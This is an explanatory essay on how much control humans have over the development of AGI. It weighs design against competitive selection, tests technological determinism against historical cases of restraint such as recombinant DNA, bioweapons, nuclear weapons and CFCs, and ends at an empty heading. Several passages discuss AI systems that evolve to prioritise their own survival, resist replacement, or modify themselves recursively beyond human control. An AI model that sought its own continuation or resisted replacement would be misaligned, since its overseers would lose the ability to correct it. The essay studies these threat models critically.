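# How far humans can control the path to artificial general intelligence, and why a halt to competition is thought unrealistic

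## The claim, its terms and what full control would require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who worry about the result disagree about how much control anyone will have over its trajectory, meaning which systems people build, who builds them, how fast, with what properties and with what lasting effects. Some think human decisions, good or bad, determine the trajectory. Others think competition mostly determines it, and that the systems that matter in the end will be the ones that outlast the rest, whatever their makers intended.

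Both views appear in a short exchange on LessWrong, a web forum that often discusses AI risk. Davey Morse, the founder of a company that made an experimental AI-powered social network, opened it with a post collected in *All of Davey Morse's Comments + Replies*. His impression, offered without a count, was that about half of the forum's posts on making AI safe rest on the assumption that human design will determine how AGI turns out, and about half on the assumption that the AGIs that survive will be those that evolve to survive. He suggested that someone sort the popular posts by assumption and work out when each assumption is more useful for prediction.

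Another user asked why it could not be both. The user wrote that whether AGI goes well is "fully and completely up to us" if people do the right things, though nobody yet knows what those are or how to find them. The user thought people would probably fail to do them, in which case the AGIs that last would be those that evolve to last, and humans would largely control the outcome at first, but less and less over time. Morse generally agreed, objecting only to the hope of complete control. He thought doing the right things, such as halting all AGI competition within and between countries, was "so completely unrealistic" that people would do better to study futures in which human design and selection pressures interact.

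By late 2026 the question is practical. A few companies release leading models within months of one another, and the United States and China are the two leading states. Developers also use their own models for coding and other research work, so AI systems do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors.

### Design and selection

Design is the deliberate choice of a system's properties, or of the rules under which people build and use systems. A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests is designing, and so is a parliament that requires tests before release. Selection occurs when some variants of a system, firm or practice spread because they survive longer or others copy them more, whether or not anyone intended it.

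Both breeders' choices and survival shape dogs. A breeder who wants flat-faced dogs mates her flattest-faced animals generation after generation and gets roughly the face she wanted, but also dogs that struggle to breathe, which she did not intend. Buyers pay more for some puppies than for others, so kennels that breed the popular look expand. Infections kill some dogs whatever their pedigree. A dog that escapes and joins a pack of strays passes on whatever traits keep strays alive, without a breeder choosing them. All of this shapes the dogs in a town fifty years later, so it makes little sense to ask whether breeders or survival produced them, though one can ask how much each contributed to a given trait.

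### The argument in steps

Morse packed his reply into a single sentence, so a reader has to supply the steps. Laid out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The trajectory of AGI is completely up to people only if they halt AGI competition within and between countries. (Empirical: a claim about what control requires.)
2. They will not halt it. (Empirical: a forecast.)
3. While competition lasts, survival and copying partly settle which AGIs exist later. (Empirical.)
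4. Human design also affects the result, at least at first. (Empirical.)
5. People who want AGI to go well should give their attention to the futures they can realistically expect. (Strategic.)

Conclusion: they should give their attention to futures in which design and selection both operate. (Strategic.)

The argument is valid in this form, but its empirical premises alone establish only that the future will be a mixture. The advice comes from the last premise, which is easy to accept without scrutiny. An improbable outcome can still be worth working toward if it would do enough good and if effort can make it more likely.

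Morse's argument also depends heavily on his forecast that a halt is unrealistic. In another thread he wrote that the best strategy depends on whether people can ultimately control superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. If they can, he thought, the best strategy is to coordinate its development across companies and nations. So he doesn't object to coordination itself, and someone who thinks a halt is feasible could accept most of his reasoning and still campaign for one. Keep the Future Human, an essay by a scientist who wants governments to close off the route to AGI and superintelligence, disputes the forecast. It argues that limits would need international cooperation, but less than one might think.

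### What a halt would stop

Part of the disagreement comes from the scope of what Morse calls unrealistic. A halt here means a binding requirement that all capable developers and states stop work that advances AI beyond a set level. Pacing is milder. It slows or caps the rate of frontier progress without stopping it and, like a halt, does not abolish competition.

Any such rule needs a threshold that inspectors can measure, and the term AGI doesn't specify one. A guest on the radio programme Science Friday pointed out that OpenAI has defined AGI in terms of automating economically valuable tasks, while DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has described it in terms of most human cognitive tasks. If a system could do much of the office work people are paid for but still failed at many unpaid tasks, the two companies would disagree about whether it was AGI.

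Keep the Future Human gets around this by measuring computation. Its worked example sets a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) for training a model, and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running it. The United States government would begin by asking every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed the training limit. It would then press other countries that host AI development to take similar steps, while telling them that the American pause might not be permanent. These first steps are meant to lead to a full halt, but they would fall short of one because a developer outside American reach could carry on.

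The essay predicts that an enormous AI and hardware industry would keep working under the ceiling. The proposed accounting also leaves out trial models that developers train and then discard on human judgment, so a company could keep producing variants and have people select the best. A halt of this kind would therefore stop the competition to build ever more capable systems but leave most other commercial competition alone. Morse's example, a halt to *all* AGI competition, might mean only that, or it might mean an end to every contest among AI developers. The narrower halt is much less far-fetched, and an argument that the broader one is impossible does not automatically apply to it.

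### Morse's view of which systems last

In his essay *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, Morse assumes that natural selection will eventually shape superintelligence more than any initial choice by developers. He pictures a competitive market in which people build and release every kind of digital agent. Agents that don't prioritize their own survival tend not to last, he reasons, so the superintelligence that survives the most will be one that tries to survive. He finds support in instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to keep operating and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal.

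Morse put the general principle more briefly in *Davey Morse's Shortform*, writing that things which survive will have the characteristics that best help them survive. He admitted that this sounds tautological but maintained that it helps with prediction. A commenter replied that evolutionary theory predicts no such thing, arguing that most traits become fixed in a population by chance and that only about a fifth of a genome like the human one can be adaptive at all. The commenter added that if one outcome has a 2 percent chance and every other outcome has 1 percent, the most likely outcome still has a 98 percent chance of not happening. Identifying the fittest imaginable goal for an AI therefore does not show that future AIs will have it.

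A simpler gap in the reasoning is that something can survive without *trying* to survive. A reader of the essay noted that there are around 10<sup>28</sup> pelagibacter, the most abundant life form on Earth, and around 10<sup>10</sup> humans. The bacteria have done very well without any conception of themselves. Similarly, an AI model might spread to millions of machines because it is cheap and does what its users ask, with no drive of its own to persist. Morse could answer that such a model survives only as long as its users want it, and that a system able to resist replacement would outlast it. That may be true, but it depends on how much power the systems have and how closely people watch them, which the general principle doesn't address.

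The same reader asked whether AI agents reproduce in a way enough like organisms for the comparison to hold. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the answer matters a great deal. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he says the crucial detail about a frightening computer is whether it evolved through natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. In a paper also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that an alien species, or a machine that aliens built, would almost certainly trace back to natural selection, and so might well share human vices such as a hunger for dominance. Whether an AI that human engineers built belongs in the same class is a separate question.

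Morse still hopes that a self-interested superintelligence might come to count other living things as part of its "self", and he wants laboratories to encourage this by training early systems to identify with all life and to think in centuries. He calls this alignment by selection, which means producing several kinds of AI and helping the friendlier kinds to flourish. One critic objected that selection among individuals works much faster than selection among groups, so humanity would be finished long before cooperative systems showed any advantage. Morse replied that a superintelligence need not wait for evolution, because it could foresee the long-run benefit and choose accordingly. He concedes quite a lot here, because if the outcome depends on what a system foresees and how far ahead it cares to look, it depends on properties that its designers had some chance to influence.

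### Four conditions for full control

Full control means that deliberate human choices determine every important feature of the path to artificial general intelligence. This requires four things. Suppose a group of people has a particular future in mind.

1. They must know which designs lead to which outcomes. Otherwise a good result is luck.
2. They must be able to build what they specified.
3. They must be able to prevent others from building something that would undo the result.
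4. They must keep all of this up over time, because a trajectory has no final day.

Full control would require knowledge, the ability to build, prevention and persistence, and none of these can replace another. Suppose *n* developers produce the systems *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>*n*</sub>, and the outcome is a function *f*(*d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>*n*</sub>). Knowledge means understanding *f*. The ability to build means that the system a developer produces matches the one it intended. Even a developer that does both perfectly controls only one input to *f*, so control also requires prevention, which means keeping everyone else's systems within a range that leaves the outcome intact. Persistence means that all of this holds at every later date.

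The unnamed user in the exchange conceded that knowledge is scarce. Morse once asked whether anyone had mapped possible circumstances (such as OpenAI reaching superintelligence first, or there being no armistice with China) to strategies that would protect people in each. The good safety papers he had read mostly connected one set of circumstances with one or a few strategies. A design that is safe when one careful company runs it may still be disastrous if fifty careless companies run it.

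Modern AI systems are hard to build to specification because developers train them instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and their internal workings are difficult to interpret. Keep the Future Human proposes to avoid this difficulty by assembling powerful systems from several parts, some of them ordinary software. Some parts might still be opaque, but none of those would come near AGI by itself. The whole system would be "strictly controllable", which primarily means that humans stay deeply and centrally involved in what it does. If this works, developers would be much better able to build what they intend, but it would not stop a rival from building a system without that human involvement.

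To work, a halt would have to stop thieves and small developers as well as declared competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that China could quite plausibly steal the weights of a leading American model (the learned numbers that make up the model), since the two countries hack each other constantly. A thief with the weights would not need to train the model. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model openly, Morse doubted that anyone could still prevent self-improving agents, because millions of developers now seemed to have the materials. A commenter replied that nobody knew whether R1-style training could produce runaway self-improvement, however much computing power it used, because it depended on having enough good automatic graders for the model's answers. Open release clearly enlarges the group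 that a halt would have to cover, but it is much less clear how many people in that group could build something that changes the outcome.

A single authority strong enough to block all rivals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, would also meet this condition without a halt, though very few people would then make the choices. Read strictly, the first premise of Morse's argument is therefore too strong. It is also incomplete, because a halt would not show which designs are good or how to build them, though it could give people time to find out.

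Persistence looks like the most demanding condition. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an essay against the idea that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal, uses the image of a balanced pencil. A skilful hand may keep it upright for a considerable time, but eventually a puff of wind tips it over for good. Morse gives more specific reasons to doubt that AI goals will stay locked: many companies are making many kinds of AI, and developers keep updating their models with further training. He thinks asking which AGIs people will design is useful only until AGIs modify themselves recursively, each version producing the next.

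The pencil image fits an arrangement whose risk of failure stays constant. If an arrangement has an independent 1 percent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting fifty years is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 percent, and its chance of lasting a century is about 37 percent. Given long enough, it almost surely fails. But if people learn from experience and the risk halves every year from the same starting point, the chance that it ever fails stays just under 2 percent. Whether the arrangement lasts therefore depends on how fast the yearly risk shrinks, and competition that makes each year's systems stronger than the last works against that reduction.

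### Partial control

Control is only partial if any of the four conditions fails. People who don't know what to ask for will get the wrong thing, even if they can build exactly what they ask for. If they know what they want but can't build it, they will get an approximation. If prevention fails, someone else's system helps determine the outcome. If persistence fails, the first decades may go as planned but later ones may not.

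Partial control can still be very large, however. Breeders produced the dachshund and the Great Dane from the same stock, though none of them knew the genetics behind a dachshund's legs and no kennel club has ever supervised every mating in a city. The unnamed user said that a world without the right safeguards would still be "largely up to us at first", and Morse did not dispute it. Early choices could matter a great deal, because they help determine which systems compete later and how much power those systems start with. Morse may well have shown that full control is out of reach, but that leaves open almost every degree of partial control, from steering most of what happens to steering hardly any of it.

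## Whether societies can steer or refuse a technology

Technological determinism is the view that human choices cannot much alter the course of technology. If determinists are right, people have only slight control over how AGI develops, and the outcome depends mainly on what is physically possible and what is profitable. Scholars have argued over the view for decades, mostly about bicycles, power stations and other machines that already exist. Three people who are trying to build AGI have applied it to AI most bluntly.

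### The case that the course is fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. The three came from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor over the move.

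One argument that societies cannot steer or refuse a technology starts from the fact that every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or light a street with electricity before anyone could generate it. On this view, the possible inventions form a tree whose shape people discover but cannot choose. Once an invention's prerequisites exist, several people tend to reach it at about the same time. Societies then adopt it, because any that decline a really useful technology fall behind those that accept it.

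The evidence for simultaneous invention is good. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran their jet engines within a month or so of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train an AI model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

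Civilizations that develop separately also converge on similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés arrived in the New World in 1519, the society he met had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years, yet it had irrigation, cities on a grid, a concept of zero, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem that societies share. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of octopuses and their relatives, which evolved separately but have much the same lens, iris and retina.

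Applied to AI, the argument is that systems that replace workers will win customers from systems that assist them. A tool that helps a cleaner is useful only with a cleaner in the room, while a thousand robots that clean by themselves can clean a thousand rooms without any workers. Barnett and colleagues think the same comparison holds for virtually every job. Companies that insist on keeping people in the work would then lose to companies that don't, and a nation that declined AI would quickly fall far behind the rest.

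### Testing the evidence

Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are dispensable. If Hall had gone into law, Héroult's process would still have given the world cheap aluminium. But this is weak evidence about what would happen if every society able to build a technology refused it. Hall and Héroult each worked where anyone was free to try and buyers were waiting, and neither of their governments forbade the process.

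A list of things that people invented more than once is also a biased sample, because it leaves out anything that nobody invented. Luke Drago illustrates this in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, with Roman concrete, whose recipe later builders lost for nearly two thousand years. If the Romans had never made it, nobody would know that anything was missing. He also mentions a geared machine that the ancient Greeks used to track the heavens in the second century BC. Nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD, although the materials had been available all along. Drago has a commercial interest of his own, as the co-founder of a company that makes AI to assist individual people.

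The Aztec comparison is weaker than it looks. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies that distant civilizations developed independently. But Drago points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys and never on carts, even though the Maya built paved causeways, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago disagrees, because people can push a barrow, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. The historians may well be right, since a handcart is not much of an improvement in steep country. If so, local conditions, and not the tech tree alone, decided whether an available technology was worth using.

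*No True Scotland* collects surprising divergences of this kind among premodern societies and treats them as a sign that there are more viable branches than people would naively assume. It is much less clear how far these cases apply to a modern economy, where ideas cross the world in a day. Modern examples tend to concern the form a technology takes. Households would have had refrigeration either way, but according to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, their refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning natural gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades ago.

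Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have sometimes held a technology back. They discount nuclear power as an example because coal and gas do the same job for nearly the same price. They say the true test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite international efforts to stop them. They also note that Protestantism grew even though Catholic monarchies censored the printing press, and that smugglers took designs for industrial machinery out of Britain despite a ban on exporting the machines. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but it lost that fight within five years. They concede that human cloning looks like a real exception, but say it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. Their metaphor of a stream in a valley suggests a broader claim than the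 one they end up defending, which is that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

Drago says the determinists' claim is unfalsifiable because they can infer whether a technology offered a decisive advantage from whether people developed it. That criticism is fair when someone judges the advantage after the event. But the claim can be tested by rating the advantage beforehand and then looking at what happened. This is possible with nuclear weapons, which the determinists themselves chose as the test.

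In each of the failed controls, an authority tried to deny people something they wanted and could get elsewhere. Even attempts of that kind sometimes succeed for a long time. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion started by Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies how people might gradually lose influence to AI, gave the example of Chinese silk. China kept silk-making from spreading westward for several centuries after the Silk Road opened, despite enormous rewards for anyone who could obtain the technique.

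### Competition as the mechanism

Prerequisites explain what people can invent at a given date, but not why a society would adopt an invention it dislikes. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, calls his answer military–economic adaptationism. He summarized it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization.

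Critics of determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". When a new technology appears, most groups are free to ignore it. Once one group uses it to become richer or better armed, the others come under pressure to adopt it, and those that don't lose resources to those that do. Societies therefore converge on the same outcome, even though each makes its own choice at every step.

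This helps to explain why scholars disagree. Those who study a single workshop or committee see people with ideas and interests making decisions, while those who study centuries see trends that no one decided on. Dafoe imagines scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves, and who dismiss a colleague for claiming that the water rises when the moon is overhead. The colleague is right about the tide but cannot explain what causes it. Dafoe proposes competition as the mechanism behind long-term historical trends.

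The pressure can work without a war, because governments imagine a defeat and reform to prevent it. This makes the account harder to check, since a government that arms itself out of fear of a rival looks much like one whose leaders believe in military greatness. Dafoe acknowledges this methodological problem.

Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had openly refused a technology, and found Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, the state gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns until, by his account, the country had lost the technology. Historians doubt that the loss was so complete, since lords kept guns in their armouries and farmers used them against animals. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and gave the Japanese white flags to use when they wanted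 him to stop. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

In Dafoe's other, milder example, Britain long had small local power stations, which one historian thought better suited to its idea of democracy. Around the time of the Second World War their cost became excessive, and the country moved to a national grid.

Two examples can't establish a general law. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* argues more broadly that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that leaders are more willing to speed up adoption when competition among states increases. If so, governments should have more room to decline a technology when rivalry is weaker.

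The size and speed of the advantage matter most. If the economy of a country that adopts a technology gains 2 percent a year on that of a country that refuses it, its relative size doubles in 35 years, which leaves the second country plenty of time to change its mind. If the gain is 20 percent a year, doubling takes less than four years. Distance matters too. Dafoe's interviewer remarked that Japan was able to make its choice because it was an island, and would have had far less freedom on the Asian steppe. The pressure to adopt also weakens when those who are ahead can't or don't want to exploit their lead. Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, although the claim that a country is losing ground to an adversary is still influential in domestic politics.

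The mechanism also requires at least one society to adopt the technology. If one society refuses, the rest can overtake it, but if every capable society refuses, none of them faces pressure from an adopter. Japan's experience is therefore evidence about refusing alone. Whether rivals can keep to a joint refusal when each might gain by breaking it is a separate question that game theorists have studied extensively.

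### Timing, order and form

Barnett and colleagues allow one choice, whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. They seem to overlook that if people can change when technologies arrive, they can also change at least part of the order, even if the technologies all arrive in the end. Suppose that on the present course full automation is eight years away and a reliable method for controlling such systems is ten years away. Delaying automation by three years, or developing the control method three years sooner, would put the control method first.

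Differential technological development means deliberately changing the order in which technologies arrive, and Drago builds most of his reply on it. He remarks that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. His main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidized for years until it could compete with coal and oil. Another is the Apollo programme, which put people on the moon long before any market would have paid for it. He also counts AI itself. Google published the neural-network design behind today's language models when keeping it secret would have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Drago believes that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer.

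Dafoe's view of timing suggests a smaller effect. Ideas about training neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could have experimented with them, so a breakthrough was unlikely to come very late. Each invention therefore has a firm earliest date and a less definite latest one. The donors and publications that Drago lists may have shifted AI by years within that range, though nobody has a good way to measure this. All of Drago's examples are of people speeding something up, and cheap solar power has not stopped people from burning coal. His examples are much better evidence that societies can steer a technology than that they can refuse one.

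Steering is still difficult. Dafoe's favourite example is the seatbelt, which people could have invented before the car. To steer in this way, someone has to see two workable paths, pick one that others aren't already taking, and foresee where each leads. The effort may also make little difference if the market would have done the same work slightly later. People worried about AI safety helped develop a way to train chatbots on human ratings, which made the products much more useful. Dafoe guesses that without them, companies might have developed it perhaps two years later, because customers want assistants that follow instructions. He still thinks safety research is a very good bet, particularly on problems that the market won't solve in time.

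The form that advanced AI takes may also be open to choice. Drago would like companies to build systems that assist people, models controlled by a single user, and superhuman tools for narrow tasks, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He expects demand for these systems to grow as automation spreads, since people will pay to stay employable, and more customers would mean faster improvement. Determinists would object that an assistant can never do more than the person it assists has time for. Drago's argument only requires assistive systems to stay competitive for a good while, though he admits he cannot guarantee this. He also admits that the opportunity may close, since people who have already lost their wages would have little money to spend on such systems.

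Delay can be valuable even if a technology will eventually be built. One commenter in the discussion under Kulveit's piece noted that a car going at 60 miles an hour will stop whether the driver brakes gently or hits a wall, but the difference matters to the passengers. Barnett and colleagues say that a single generation without human clones tells us little about resisting technology. Another commenter countered that delaying superintelligence by a single generation might let people learn how to build it properly.

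People can believe in technological determinism and still dislike where technology is heading. The self-described technodeterminist who wrote *Water Above the Ocean* worries about AI because of that belief, doubting that governments will treat citizens well once they no longer depend on their labour. *Human agency at stake* concludes that automation is inevitable but that its inevitability isn't what curtails human agency.

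Kulveit raises a deeper objection, that the determinist argument treats humanity's present inability to act together as permanent. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated today, but he sees a trend toward more coordination, and thinks a civilization that could act on its intentions would be able to choose which technologies to develop. He pictures a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that leaves humans powerless. One reply was that the first group has almost no chance of winning. Kulveit doesn't measure the trend, but the determinists' own list of examples supports him somewhat, because the monarchs and export bans on it mostly date from centuries when governments had hardly any mechanisms for joint restraint. The agreements of the past sixty years are better evidence of how well those mechanisms work.

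### How common restraint is

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, was puzzled that people who feared a machine would destroy the world spent so little time considering not building it. She argued that restraint is ordinary, and listed technologies that people have slowed or declined, including nuclear power, geoengineering, genetic modification and a good deal of medical research. In one of her examples, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. The block lasted from the 1970s into the 2000s, involved no treaty and was hardly noticed outside medicine.

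AI Impacts went on to study what it calls resisted technological temptations, where people gave up something valuable for reasons of safety or ethics. The work helps correct the idea that whatever is profitable gets built. But its sampling problem is the reverse of the determinists', because a technology that nobody pursued may never have been as valuable as it appears. It also matters whether people refused a technology or only postponed it, as with a vaccine that arrives thirty years late. The best-known attempts at restraint differ considerably in both respects.

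### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that common bacteria might acquire toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, yet no violation is known. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

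The US National Institutes of Health turned this into guidelines in 1976, which mattered because the institutes paid for much of the research. A group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, broke them by using a DNA carrier before the institutes had certified it. The researchers said they destroyed the material and started again. Within a few years, the feared harms had not appeared and officials had relaxed the rules.

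Berg asked for very little in his letter. The field was small, its members knew one another, most of them depended on the same few funders, and everyone expected to go back to work soon. The episode shows that scientists can stop long enough to agree on precautions, which is closer to pacing a technology than to halting it.

### Human cloning and germline editing

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people for reproduction, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The United States has no federal law on the subject. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, there is no verified birth of a cloned human. A company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 but never produced evidence. The technical barriers are now lower, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys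 in 2018. Researchers have also cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, so the restraint has covered only births.

A commenter under Kulveit's post thought that refusing human cloning meant refusing something valuable, because cloning could give a country any number of its greatest mathematicians. Barnett and colleagues would answer that the country would have to wait for them to grow up. That seems right, and it fits Dafoe's account. A government that cloned geniuses would face outrage immediately but see the benefit only after twenty or thirty years, so no rival has felt much pressure to start.

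The norm against germline editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on, has clearly been violated. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the questions of safety. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in the hope of protecting them from HIV. He had kept his work quiet until they were born. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The norm survived, but it did not prevent the births, and at least one American start-up has since raised money to study embryo editing.

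### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, yet at almost the same time it was expanding its own germ weapons programme through military laboratories and a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

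In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the biological weapons programme continued. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme existed in 1992. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001.

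The ban on germ weapons is probably the most discouraging precedent for AGI. The largest violation was by the Soviet Union, which had helped create the treaty. It lasted almost two decades, and a fatal accident did not expose it. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969. It lost little by doing so because it already had a vast nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders had one too but evidently reached a different conclusion, so a weapon's military value depends partly on who is assessing it. The ban still achieved something, since no government now openly claims a right to such weapons.

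### Nuclear tests and nuclear weapons

Attempts to limit nuclear testing, the determinists' chosen test case, have had mixed results. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three complied, partly because fallout is easy to detect. France and China did not join the treaty, and China conducted the last atmospheric test in 1980. The treaty did not cover underground explosions, which were harder to tell apart from earthquakes, and the superpowers moved their testing underground. In 1996 negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has never entered into force. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

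Nuclear weapons spread less than people expected. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen, twenty or twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five of them as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all took steps toward a bomb and gave up, and Japan and Germany could have built one decades ago but did not.

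These countries declined a weapon that the determinists rate as orders of magnitude more powerful than the alternatives. A commenter under Kulveit's post added that total stockpiles have fallen since the Cold War and that no state has used the bomb again in war, which suggests some ability to steer. Barnett and colleagues could correctly reply that many of the countries that declined had American protection as a substitute, and that no great power has disarmed. Competition drove the leading rivals and a few other states with frightening neighbours to acquire the weapons, while pressure and security guarantees kept most of the countries able to build them from doing so. An AGI regime that worked equally well would still leave several states with the technology.

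### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut CFC production and later strengthened it to phase them out. Every UN member state has joined. The parties have eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals the treaty covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition around 2040.

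A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest of them supported controls once it expected to sell replacements. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Smugglers still ran a black market in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Monitoring stations far from any factory had detected the violation, because the gas accumulates in air that anyone can sample.

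This is the most complete case of restraint. It is global and has lasted almost forty years, but it required little sacrifice because nobody had to give up refrigeration. It is therefore weak evidence that societies could give up AGI, though decent evidence that they could swap one kind of AI for another if Drago's alternatives turn out to be nearly as good.

### Features that went with success

The famous cases are too few, and their features overlap too much, to establish which features caused the success. AGI resembles nuclear weapons more than it resembles CFCs, and its promise of commercial profit makes it harder still to steer or refuse. The ratings for AGI are rough judgments about frontier systems in 2026.

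| Feature | Where it helped | Where its absence hurt | How AGI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitutes | New gases replaced CFCs; alliances replaced the bomb for some states | No ordinary weapon matches a nuclear one | Poor to middling: assistants and narrow tools cover many uses, but may lose to full automation |
| Visible violations | Fallout from atmospheric tests; CFCs in the air | The Soviet Union hid germ weapons in civilian institutes | Mixed: large data centres are conspicuous, while the work inside them is not, which is why proposals turn to inspecting chips |
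| Few producers | A few chemical companies; a small community of DNA researchers | Encryption software spread across the internet | Mixed: few companies lead and few make advanced chips, but theft and open release add more |
| Low military value | Recombinant DNA pause, cloning, CFCs | Soviet leaders wanted germ weapons even with a nuclear arsenal | Poor: states expect large military uses |
| Slow rewards for breaking ranks | A cloned genius takes decades to grow up | Competitors in the insulin race hoped to win within months | Poor: developers expect an advantage within months or years |

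## How selection acts on AI systems

Competition pushes societies to adopt AI and also affects which AI systems they end up with. Developers build more versions of a model than they release, customers drop many of the products they try, and rivals copy whatever did well. Morse expects this kind of selection to shape superintelligence more than developers' initial choices do. Selection clearly happens in AI already, but it is much less clear which traits it favours and whether it can favour traits that nobody wants.

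### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they come from (inheritance), and some variants must leave more successors than others (differential success). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to languages, companies or software.

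In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI will meet all three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in how widely variants spread. He expects many kinds of AI agents because an army, a bank and a private individual want different things from them. Developers usually build on existing systems by modifying an older model, reusing its training data, or training a new model to imitate it. Exact copying isn't necessary, because the Price equation, a general formula for how traits change in a population, only requires some similarity between one generation and the next. People also use and copy some systems more than others.

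One of his examples is the web browser. Google's Chrome gained users while Microsoft's Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many websites. Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer and now builds its Edge browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival's product even while the two companies were competing.

### Levels of selection

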